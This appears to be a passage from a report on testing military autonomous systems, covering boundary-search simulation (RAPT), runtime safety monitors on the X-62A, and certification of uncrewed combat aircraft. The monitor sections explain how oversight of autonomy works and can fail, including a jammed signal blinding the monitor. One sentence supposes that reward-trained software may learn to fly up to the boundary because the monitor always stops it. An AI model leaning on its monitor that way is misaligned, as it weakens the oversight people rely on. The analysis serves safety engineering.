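RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. For example, moving an obstacle slightly may close a channel and turn a safe passage into a collision. In the doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) argues that testers learn little from missions the vehicle is almost certain to complete or almost certain to fail.

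The process has six steps:

1. The test engineer lists what may vary, such as obstacle positions or starting battery charge, and sets a range for each. The engineer also decides how to score a mission. In the 2017 study, one score recorded whether the vehicle reached the goal and another whether it reached the recovery point, so there were four possible outcomes.
2. The software runs a first batch of scenarios, chosen at random.
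3. It fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the scores of scenarios nobody has run.
4. It generates many candidate scenarios, uses the surrogate to pick those most likely to lie near a boundary, and runs them in the full simulator. It then refits the surrogate and repeats the step until it has used up its allotted runs.
5. It groups the completed missions by outcome and pairs missions that were very similar but ended differently.
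6. The engineers choose some of these pairs and run them with a real vehicle.

In 2017 the surrogate was a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a score for each untested scenario and attaches an uncertainty that grows with distance from the completed runs. The software ranked a candidate *x* by

information(*x*) = |slope of the predicted score at *x*|^*g* × (uncertainty at *x*)^*v*,

where *g* and *v* set the balance between the two terms. A steep slope suggests a boundary, and high uncertainty means that there are few completed runs nearby. Multiplying them keeps the search from sampling the same stretch of boundary again and again.

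The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long. Mullins therefore devised a faster version that uses only the completed runs nearest to a candidate. It multiplies the disagreement among their outcomes by their average distance from the candidate. Suppose three of a candidate's five nearest runs succeeded and two failed. Six of the ten pairs have different outcomes, so the disagreement is 0.6, and with an average distance of 0.2 the candidate scores 0.12 (taking *g* and *v* as 1). A second candidate, with four successes and one failure at an average distance of 0.4, has a disagreement of 0.4 and scores 0.16, so the software runs it first.

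### How many runs it saves

Mullins measured the saving on mathematical functions with known boundaries by counting the runs each method needed to cover those boundaries. The baseline method spread its runs evenly over the whole space.

| Test function | Even spread | Gaussian process search | Nearest-neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, mixed slopes and cliffs | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Two inputs, sharp boundaries | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
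| Three inputs, sharp boundaries | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbour search needed less than half as many runs as an even spread where boundaries were sharp, but only an eighth fewer on the mixed function. Adding a third input raised the number of runs it needed from 500 to 12,100. The search reduces the number of runs needed to test many parameters together, but that number still rises steeply with each added parameter.

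Parameters that don't affect the result make the search less efficient. When Mullins added up to ten of them, the share of runs that landed near a boundary fell by about 90%. With a refined version of the search, which estimates how much each parameter matters and gives less weight to the unimportant ones, the share fell by only about 15%.

The 2017 article gives no run count for its six-parameter vehicle, so nobody can calculate directly how much of the 694 days the search would save. Mullins later studied a harder mission with 18 parameters, including the start time (which determined the tide), obstacle positions and the period in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. Engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's Keyport division helped choose the parameters. Mullins submitted a million runs for the refined search and another million spread evenly.

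At one minute per run, a million runs would take 694 days on one computer, or about 17 hours on a thousand. They would be enough to try only about two values of each parameter in every combination, whereas trying ten values of each would take 10^18 runs.

In this study, the search produced a more useful set of missions because it covered a wider variety of cases in the same number of runs. It took 20% fewer samples on the most common boundary and at least 50% more on the others. On average, its samples were only about 10% closer to a boundary.

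Comparing paired missions can also help engineers find the cause of a failure. In one pair, the important difference was the length of the transmission period. With a shorter period, the vehicle left an obstructed area earlier and saved enough fuel to finish the mission, but it then became trapped between obstacles and a forbidden zone and crossed the zone to get home. An engineer who saw only the failed mission might have blamed the obstacles and overlooked the transmission period.

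### Testing the predictions in water

Mullins and the RAPT team tested the tool's predictions at Keyport in November 2017. They chose five pairs of missions from about 120,000 completed simulations, but had time for only 24 runs in the water.

Before the trial, the team ran 2,000 slightly altered simulations of each of the ten chosen missions. These showed that several missions were much closer to a boundary than the main search had indicated, and revealed some boundaries the search had missed. The team therefore prepared versions of two pairs with the missions further from the boundary, so that small errors would be less likely to change the result.

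In the water, the currents bore almost no relation to the simulator's tidal data. The vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation, although the dissertation is inconsistent about whether it was faster or slower. Two of the five pairs of missions went as predicted, though bad weather limited one of them to a single run. In a third, the vehicle made the predicted decision about whether to abandon a waypoint, but the rest of its route differed. In the other two, both missions fell on the same side of the boundary until the team used the altered versions, and even then one vehicle turned back earlier than predicted.

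Mullins counts the trial as a success because every behaviour the team saw had appeared in either the main search or the extra simulations. This is good evidence that RAPT can help testers choose live trials, but much weaker evidence that simulated missions can replace them. The simulator's predictions went wrong even though the engineers had already calibrated it with measurements of the vehicle's drag, speed and battery use in Chesapeake Bay.

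The trial also left a large part of the simulation gap untested. The vehicle had no sonar that could detect obstacles, so the team marked out forbidden zones and fed the software simulated sonar readings of them. The vehicle operated in real currents and with real navigation errors, but the trial could not show whether it would have detected real obstacles.

### When the simulator and the sea disagree

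Some errors shift every result in the same direction. If the real current slows the vehicle, it will arrive late on every mission against the current, and the boundaries will move together. Mullins calls this execution bias and suggests that software could learn to detect it during a trial and correct the remaining predictions.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, with changing currents and drift in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. The same scenario could end in complete success, a missed survey area or entry into a forbidden zone. These random errors turned the sharp boundary between outcomes into a band in which the results on either side were both possible. In tests on mathematical functions, once the band was wide enough,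 the search chose its runs no more selectively than even sampling would have.

Continuous measurements partly solve this problem. Testers can record the vehicle's closest distance as well as whether it entered the zone. In the 2019 study, boundaries based on distances to the waypoint and recovery point stayed stable even when drift made the vehicle consistently miss its target. The vehicle was still making the same decisions but navigating badly, and testers could not tell this from a pass-or-fail score. They still need that score to judge whether the vehicle meets its requirement.

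Besides validation, a simulator needs accreditation, the official decision that it is good enough for a particular use. DoD Instruction 5000.61 covers both. The Keyport results could support accreditation for choosing live tests, because a wrong prediction would usually waste only a run. A team that wanted to count simulated missions towards a failure rate would need much closer agreement between simulated and real missions, including real missions that the engineers had not used to tune the simulator.

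When a live run differs from the simulation, engineers have to find out why. At Keyport, they could have replayed each mission in the simulator with the current measured that day. If the replay matched the real route, the tidal data would be the likely cause. If it didn't, they would need to check the models of the vehicle and its navigation.

After correcting the simulator, the team has to repeat the search, because the boundaries may have moved. It also needs fresh live runs to check the correction. With 24 live runs, it might use 16 to correct the simulator and keep eight for the check. The team should decide beforehand how much error it will accept, for example an arrival time within two minutes of the prediction, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever error remains.

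### Random variation and other search tools

Automatic domain randomization is a simpler alternative in which software keeps varying the conditions of the simulated missions. The Department of Defense recommends it for exposing safety hazards and unusual cases, and for generating data to train and improve the autonomy software. Many of the simulated missions are uneventful, but the method can find failures under conditions where a surrogate model predicts none, so a test team has good reason to use both.

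RAPT's results, like those of any trials aimed at weak spots, don't give a failure rate directly. Random variation gives a realistic one only if each condition appears as often as it would in real missions. Importance sampling can correct for this. Testers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then reduce the weight of each failure accordingly:

estimated failure rate = (1 / *N*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

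where the sum covers the failed runs, *N* is the total number of runs, *p*(*x*) is the real probability of condition *x*, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. Suppose a strong current occurs in one real mission in a thousand, but testers use it in half of 1,000 simulated runs. If 50 of those runs fail and no others do, each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

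*Efficient Black-box Assessment of AV Safety* (2019) applied an adaptive form of this method to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that had covered more than 10 million miles on public highways. Highway data can show how often other drivers brake sharply or change lanes. Military testers rarely have comparable data, especially for conditions an enemy chooses, so their estimates would depend heavily on assumed probabilities.

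The department's 2025 guidebook lists two other search tools alongside RAPT. One is BEAST (Boundary Exploration through Adaptive Sampling Techniques), which works with JMP, a commercial statistics package. As its name indicates, it also uses completed runs to decide where to sample next. The other is MARGInS (Model-based Analysis of Realizable Goals in Systems). The guidebook doesn't compare the performance of the three tools. A team choosing among them could try each on a function with known boundaries, as Mullins did with his search methods.

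The guidebook also distinguishes boundary search from outlier detection, which flags unusual results among completed runs, such as those several standard deviations from the average. The two methods can catch different problems. If a vehicle reaches its goal by an extremely long route, a search based on pass-or-fail scores will record a success, but an outlier detector can flag the distance travelled.

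### Failures that a search can miss

A search that finds a failure in simulation gives engineers a specific case to investigate. If it finds none, failures may still remain, partly because of how the search chooses its runs. In Mullins's nearest-neighbour method, a candidate run scores zero if its neighbours all had the same outcome, however far away they are. The search can therefore miss a small region of failures surrounded by successes unless an early run happens to land in it.

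The Keyport team reduced this risk by spreading 30,000 of its 150,000 planned runs across the whole space. Even so, if a failure region filled one ten-thousandth of the space, 30,000 random runs would have about a 5% chance of missing it.

The software can also miss boundaries in results it already has. On the three-input function in the 2017 study, one grouping method identified only 60.5% of the samples near a boundary, though it made no false identifications. A second method identified 89.2%, but about one in six of its identifications was wrong.

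Failures caused by conditions outside the list of parameters are harder to find. If the simulator doesn't include fishing nets, the search can't show how the vehicle behaves when it meets one. A language model might help by reading incident reports and suggesting conditions to add. Engineers would still have to decide which suggestions were realistic and build them into the simulator, and the model could miss the same hazards they did.

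Search results can support a limited claim in an assurance case. A team might state that a search of a certain size, over listed parameters and in an accredited simulator, found no collisions, but it could not claim from this that collisions are rare at sea.

### Prospects for routine use

RAPT counts as demonstrated. Mullins wrote in 2018 that the software was installed at Keyport and that testers would use it to design more trials. The department still recommended it in 2025. Neither statement shows that testers use it routinely.

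Laboratory tools can take years to reach test ranges, as another APL project shows. Interviewed in *Testing Without Being a Tester* (Barton, 2025), the retired APL researcher Bill D'Amico described TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), a system for testing autonomous vehicles safely. After five years of development and demonstrations, TACE still needed work before the ranges could adopt it. Staff at Edwards Air Force Base have since begun to use it.

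Computing time may also limit adoption. Some simulated missions last several hours, and some autonomy software can't run faster than real time. At that speed, a million two-hour missions would take a thousand computers about 83 days. Mullins proposed training a faster model to imitate the vehicle's software and using it to search for failures. The imitation would be another source of error, so testers would have to rerun the important cases with the real software.

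The 2025 guidebook also contains a process diagram for a Joint Digital Autonomy Range. Judging by its name, this would be a shared simulated range, which could spare each programme the cost of building its own. Its status and opening date are unclear, so it counts as proposed, and a programme starting in late 2026 shouldn't depend on it.

Regression testing is the most promising routine use by 2029 to 2031. Missions near a boundary are the most sensitive to changes in the vehicle's software, so a team could keep a library of them and rerun it after every update. A thousand one-minute missions would take one computer about 17 hours. The team would also need to run a new search after major updates, because the new software might fail where the old version worked. Programmes that already have a fast simulator and regular live trials could adopt this first.

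## The X-62A aircraft: flight testing with an onboard safety monitor

A search in simulation can show testers which live flights are worth making, but it can't protect the aircraft during those flights. Learned software may react to real air and sensors in ways nobody saw in the simulator. Testers can reduce the danger by flying the software alongside a person or a simpler program that can overrule it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, has done this since 2022 with the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16.

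The aircraft is also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) because engineers can change how it handles in the air. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Chase Kohler credits it with 30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections. Kohler is the chief spokesman for the wing that includes the school, so his accounts are official.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

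The software came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The developers went from simulated F-16 combat to running their algorithms in a real jet in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). They loaded the software onto the X-62A in early December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days.

The project made 21 test flights between that month and September 2023, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported from a Pentagon update. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

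In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Debrief quotes Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, as saying that the team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the two aircraft meeting nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) confirms that these were the first such tests in the air and that they continued in 2024.

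Safety pilots were aboard throughout and could disengage the AI with a switch that worked independently of it. Kohler reports that they never had to use the switch during the dogfights. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes more problems with the programme in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He writes that the software had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation, but many of the novel behaviours that had excited its developers led the test pilots to shut it off and end the test.

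Both accounts can be true, because Kohler's claim covers only the dogfights and the shutdowns may have come on earlier flights. Wallin gives no dates or counts. If he is right, the team also lost information through the shutdowns, because a pilot who stops a manoeuvre when it looks alarming never finds out whether it was safe. Wallin concluded that developers should bring in operators much sooner.

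The official announcements show that learned software controlled a fighter at close quarters without a collision. They don't give the number of engagements, who won them, or how often pilots switched off the AI on other flights. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with a single version of the software, they would show only that the failure rate per flight is below about 13%, at 95% confidence. The flights can't be counted as 21 trials of the same system, because so much of the code changed between them.

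Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the jet exceeded 550 miles per hour as it pursued a crewed aircraft. The flight showed how much senior officials trusted the safety arrangements, but it added little evidence about the software.

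### How a monitor overrules the autonomy

A safety pilot has good judgement but slow reactions. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the nose-to-nose passes was the combined closing speed, as seems likely, two aircraft pointed straight at each other would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot at all. Runtime assurance gives the job of intervening to a program, usually in four steps:

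1. The autonomy proposes a command, such as a turn or a change of speed. The monitor doesn't trust it, whether it came from a neural network or from hand-written rules.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it obeyed. It then checks whether a trusted backup controller could still bring the vehicle to a safe state from there.
3. If the backup could do so, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
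4. If the backup could not, it takes control immediately, while it still has room to act. A ground vehicle might brake to a halt. An aircraft can't stop, so its backup might climb or fly in a circle. Once the vehicle has enough room again, the autonomy can resume.

A strange manoeuvre passes this check as long as the backup could recover from it, so a monitor of this kind might have allowed some of the behaviour that made the test pilots reach for the switch.

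Engineers often describe the safety boundary with a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the vehicle's state (its position, speed and so on). The function is positive when the vehicle has room to spare and zero at the boundary. The barrier condition limits how fast the vehicle may use up that room:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*),

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes under the chosen command, and *α* is a positive constant that engineers choose. When *h* is large, the margin may shrink quickly. As *h* approaches zero the permitted rate does too, so a vehicle that starts inside the boundary and always meets the condition never crosses it.

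Some monitors use this condition to adjust a command instead of switching to the backup. They apply the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe:

choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*_auto‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*) and *u* in *U*,

where *u*_auto is the command that the autonomy proposed, *u* is the command that the vehicle will carry out, *U* is the set of commands it is physically able to carry out, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of the difference. If the proposed command already meets the condition, the smallest correction is zero. If no command in *U* meets it, the monitor has nothing safe to choose. Engineers therefore have to place the boundary far enough from the hazard that at least one safe command always remains.

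### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at *v* = 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by *b* = 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

*v*² / (2*b*) = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres.

If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 4 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must act by the time the wall is 54 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels about 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must allow for that distance too.

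A monitor that switches to a backup would leave the vehicle alone until about that point and then brake as hard as possible. The smallest-correction rule acts earlier and more gently. Let *s* be the distance to the wall when the brakes respond, so that *h* = *s* − *v*² / (2*b*). If *u* is the vehicle's acceleration, the barrier condition becomes

*u* ≤ *b* × (*α* × *h* − *v*) / *v*.

With *α* set at 0.5 per second and the speed still at 20 m/s, the limits are as follows.

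| Distance to wall when the monitor acts | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | If the autonomy asks for +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 m | 60 m | +2 m/s² | The command passes unchanged |
| 94 m | 40 m | 0 | The vehicle holds its speed |
| 74 m | 20 m | −2 m/s² | The vehicle brakes at half strength |
| 54 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | The vehicle brakes fully |

These limits depend on an accurate braking figure. If rain halves the braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 104 metres to stop. A monitor still set for 4 m/s² would act at 54 metres, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 14 m/s. Engineers could always assume a wet road, but then a switching monitor would intervene 50 metres too early on every dry day. They could also measure the grip as the vehicle drives, but the monitor would then depend on one more sensor.

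### A monitor with a service record

The best operational evidence for this kind of monitor comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the escape manoeuvre itself and then returns control to the pilot.

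In 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving at least ten pilots. These real emergencies are much stronger evidence than a staged demonstration, but the number of saves doesn't show how often the system acted needlessly or failed to act when it should have.

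The designers were very concerned about needless interventions, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. This order makes sense because a pilot who finds a safety system a nuisance will want to switch it off, and the system can't protect anyone while it is off.

The record supports the basic design but applies only partly to an AI pilot. Human pilots seldom rely on the system, whereas software that learns by trial and reward with a monitor in place may learn to fly right up to the boundary because the monitor always stops it from crossing. Avoiding an opposing fighter is also harder than avoiding the ground, which stays still and which engineers can map beforehand. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour get more than 100 metres nearer in the 0.2 seconds that the brakes took in the example,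 and the monitor's calculations have to include an assumption about what the other pilot will do.

### Monitors on test ranges

Range safety staff have long been able to end a flight that goes wrong, for example by cutting the engine or destroying the vehicle. A monitor can save the vehicle and let the test continue. For this use, the Department of Defense refers testers to *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, a 2015 paper by Scheidt and colleagues, which describes the Johns Hopkins project behind TACE. A watchdog program aboard the vehicle takes over when the autonomy is about to break a limit the testers have set, such as the edge of the test area.

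The department's guidebook describes this type of monitor as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomy, which means it always responds the same way to the same inputs. The wrapper works with any algorithm that meets its interface requirements, and it allows quick takeovers so that a team can restart the test. Its protection lets testers try more aggressive manoeuvres than they would otherwise risk.

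The interface matters when software changes often. Each new version of the autonomy is a new test article, but the monitor may stay the same. If the vehicle, the interface and the safety limits haven't changed either, the team can keep using its evidence about the monitor. The team still has to track how often the monitor intervenes, because a new version may reach those limits far more often, or from directions that nobody tested.

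### How much evidence a monitor can save

The Department of Defense concludes more broadly that certification requires weaker evidence about the autonomy itself when a validated monitor is aboard, because testers need to show only that the autonomy stays within defined risk tolerances. Some arithmetic supports this. To show at 95% confidence that an aircraft will crash in fewer than one mission in 100,000, testers would need almost 300,000 crash-free missions if it had no monitor.

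With a monitor, the aircraft crashes only if the autonomy sends a dangerous command and the monitor misses it. If the monitor misses fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000, the autonomy can be allowed to send such a command in up to one mission in 100. Testers could support each claim separately with 95% confidence if they recorded 299 missions free of dangerous commands and 2,995 successful interventions. For 95% confidence in both claims together, they would need about 370 missions and 3,700 interventions. They can trigger the interventions themselves by feeding the monitor dangerous commands in simulation and on the range.

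This saving depends on the monitor working as well when the autonomy fails as at other times. Suppose both rely on the same satellite navigation, and a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a jammed signal that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses about one dangerous command in ten. If the autonomy sends one in every hundred missions, the aircraft will crash in about one mission in 1,000, a hundred times as often as the requirement allows. Testers would find this problem only if they jammed the signal while sending the monitor bad commands. Engineers could reduce the risk by giving the monitor a separate sensor.

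The department's claim is therefore sound for the hazards that the monitor covers, if testers have shown that the two parts don't fail together. But the monitor needs its own verification and validation, which the guidebook lists among the drawbacks. That work is manageable when the monitor is small and follows fixed rules, because engineers can analyse every branch of its logic. The guidebook also allows for machine learning in the part that detects anomalies. A learned detector might notice problems that nobody anticipated, but testers would then have to justify a second opaque component. It would be safer to let such a detector raise an alert and let only the fixed rules take control.

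### Boundaries that are hard to draw

The boundary for the wall depended only on distance and speed. An aircraft's boundary also depends on its altitude, attitude, fuel, damage and nearby aircraft, and the Department of Defense says that defining such a boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Each extra tenth of a second spent on the calculation reduces the warning distance by 2 metres at 20 m/s, and by far more for a fast jet.

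Separate limits can also conflict. A jet might have to climb to avoid a hillside just as another aircraft passes overhead, or turning away from that aircraft might take it out of the test area. Engineers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority, and testers have to test the limits together as well as individually. The department warns that safety is harder to achieve when developers add monitors late instead of designing them in. It recommends that requirements state clearly what the autonomy, the monitor and the fault-management software are each responsible for.

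Targeting is a different kind of problem. A monitor can block a weapon release outside an agreed area, because the aircraft can measure its own position. To block an attack on a bus, the monitor would have to recognise the bus, and it would probably need the same kind of vision model whose errors it was supposed to catch. The guidebook speaks of monitors preventing breaches of the rules of engagement, but this is realistic only for rules that the vehicle can check with reliable measurements. (The same difficulty affects limits on software agents that draft plans or send messages, where an unsafe action is harder to define than an unsafe altitude.)

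An aircraft can fly safely and still fail its mission. If its monitor intervenes every minute, for example, it may land undamaged without having found its target. Testers can report the number of interventions per flight hour alongside the mission results, so that a commander can see whether the autonomy flew well or depended on the monitor to stay safe. Each intervention also leaves a record of a dangerous command that did no harm, and engineers can use these records to improve the autonomy.

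### What has flown since the dogfights

Later flights have given the AI more of the pilot's job. In *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, Stickney describes flights in which Lockheed Martin's software practised evading missiles in the X-62A, and dates the milestone to 23 February 2026.

In April 2026, under a programme called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried out 27 autonomous intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Air Force accounts reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The AI used a live infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. It also locked onto the target itself, which humans had done in the dogfights, Kohler said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

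The tests used real sensor data, so they covered a part of the simulation gap that the dogfights had largely left out. The number of intercepts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the crews and probably the software version, and so are not fully independent. If each of the eight flights is counted as one trial and all went well, they support a failure rate below about 31% per flight. The T-38 is a trainer, and the accounts don't report that its pilot used decoys or tried hard to escape.

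A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, dealt more directly with runtime assurance. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team installed an outside company's autonomous agent and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep an autonomous vehicle within limits set by its users. All the ground testing for the two programmes took less than three months. Kohler doesn't report how often the rules intervened or whether they missed anything, and a programme that wanted to adopt them would need that information.

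The Air Force has also fitted several F-16s, under a programme called VENOM, with a kit that lets a pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot aboard to monitor it. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which should help testers argue that existing evidence about the F-16 still applies. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the DARPA programme, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform, and how far anyone could trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

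Automatic ground-collision avoidance is in use. Flying learned software with a safety pilot supervising is an established research practice at Edwards, and the X-62A has shown that this can work in close combat manoeuvres. Kohler expects the school to finish fitting a new radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets for flights with several aircraft and for combat beyond visual range.

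By 2029 to 2031, monitors that enforce limits on altitude, terrain clearance and test area could be routine on American test aircraft, because engineers can measure these quantities and already have a fielded example to copy. Monitors that keep several AI-controlled aircraft apart in a fight are less certain, because the boundaries move with the aircraft. Keeping aircraft apart will matter most for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that have no cockpit for a safety pilot, so testers may have to approve them one task at a time.

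## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: certifying one task at a time

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry extra sensors and missiles. A human gives broad orders, and the onboard software decides how to carry them out. The two designs so far are General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and a Y in front of either name marks a prototype. The software that plans and flies the missions is called mission autonomy, and the Air Force buys it from competing suppliers, separately from the aircraft.

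Testers therefore must judge several pairings of aircraft and software, any of which may change within months. They could not test every mission on every pairing before the first aircraft enters service, but they could approve each task when the evidence for it is good enough, much as instructors clear a student pilot for one kind of flying at a time.

### Testing the software on other aircraft first

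Before the prototypes existed, engineers flew autonomy software on stand-in aircraft, or surrogates. The Department of Defense suggests starting with a simulated aircraft, then moving to a small, cheap drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, a fighter-sized surrogate such as the X-62A, and finally the operational aircraft. Engineers already know how a well-documented surrogate flies, so when it does something odd, they can suspect the new software first.

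The Air Force has used several surrogate aircraft. In July 2023 its research laboratory flew AI software for three hours on the XQ-58 Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone made by Kratos. Project VENOM's modified F-16s offer a fighter's performance. According to the Czech news report *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* on Centrum.cz, General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger drone has served as an autonomy surrogate for more than five years, and an F-22 pilot took control of one before anyone tried this with a CCA prototype.

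Some test results from a surrogate aircraft apply to the final aircraft better than others. If the software correctly decides which of two contacts to follow on an F-16, it will probably do so on another jet that receives the same sensor data. Results for manoeuvres transfer less reliably. At 250 m/s, an aircraft pulling six times the force of gravity has a turn radius of about 1,080 metres, while one limited to four times needs about 1,650 metres. Software tuned on the first aircraft could misjudge an escape turn on the second by more than 500 metres. Testers need to repeat any test that depends on aircraft performance, sensors or computer speed on the final aircraft.

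### The prototypes' first flights and a crash

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) reports the company's claim that the aircraft flew semi-autonomously, without a remote pilot.

Early in 2026, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI flew their mission software on the prototypes, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). All three used the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned set of standards for connecting mission software to an aircraft. The flights showed that software from different companies can run on these jets, but not that the packages make equally good decisions, because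 A-GRA does not determine what the software does with the data it receives.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring no one. General Atomics traced the cause to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, as Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. YFQ-42A flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with corrected software.

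The autopilot turns a command such as "climb and turn left" into movements of the control surfaces, so a fault in it can stop the aircraft from following commands correctly, whichever supplier wrote the mission software. A runtime monitor might not have saved the aircraft if its escape manoeuvre relied on the same autopilot. Testers should therefore state the permitted weight and balance in every approval. An approval for take-off with one load should not cover another load until someone has shown that the autopilot handles both.

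### Production before the main teaming tests

The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft on 17 June 2026, ten weeks after the crash and less than eight months after the YFQ-44A's first flight. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who heads the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that the contracts cover the first three production lots and that the crash had not affected the decision to choose two companies (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*).

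The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* states that both designs meet "rigorous mission requirements" and are ready for full-scale manufacturing. The public evidence for this is much stronger for the airframes than for the missions. As of June, neither type had fired a missile or taken orders from an F-22 in the air, and the software competition was still a year from finishing.

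Buying the airframes early makes sense if they will later need only better software. But a test in 2027 might show that they need a faster computer or another sensor, which the Air Force would then have to fit to aircraft it has already built.

Tests of the aircraft in their intended role came in the following months:

- In July a YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a target that existed only in software.
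- In early October an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical orders to one YFQ-44A, which carried them out with manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.
- On 26 October several CCA flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using Shield AI's Hivemind software. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports this as a first. The company did not specify how many aircraft flew or which models, as UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* notes.
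- In November a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both types were then due to join a large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December.

The announcements describe milestones and give no running total of flight hours or interventions, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

The Air Force also has an Experimental Operations Unit for these aircraft at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and its airmen took part in the F-22 test. Involving operators this early should expose awkward orders and displays while they are easy to change. But the Department of Defense distinguishes experiments from certification, because experimenters look for unknowns and may change their objectives and criteria as they go. The unit's results can help testers decide which tasks to assess. A flight should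 count towards an approval only if testers set its conditions and pass mark beforehand.

### Adding simulated enemies and wingmen

The July missile shot was a form of live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing. Mark Shushnar of Anduril called it an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike against a simulated target" in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. An LVC test of a CCA could work as follows:

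1. The real aircraft sends its position, speed and heading to a computer on the range.
2. The computer adds simulated enemies and wingmen to the scene. People in flight simulators may control some of them.
3. It calculates what the aircraft's sensors would detect and sends these false contacts to the mission software.
4. The software reacts, the real aircraft manoeuvres, and the computer updates the scene.

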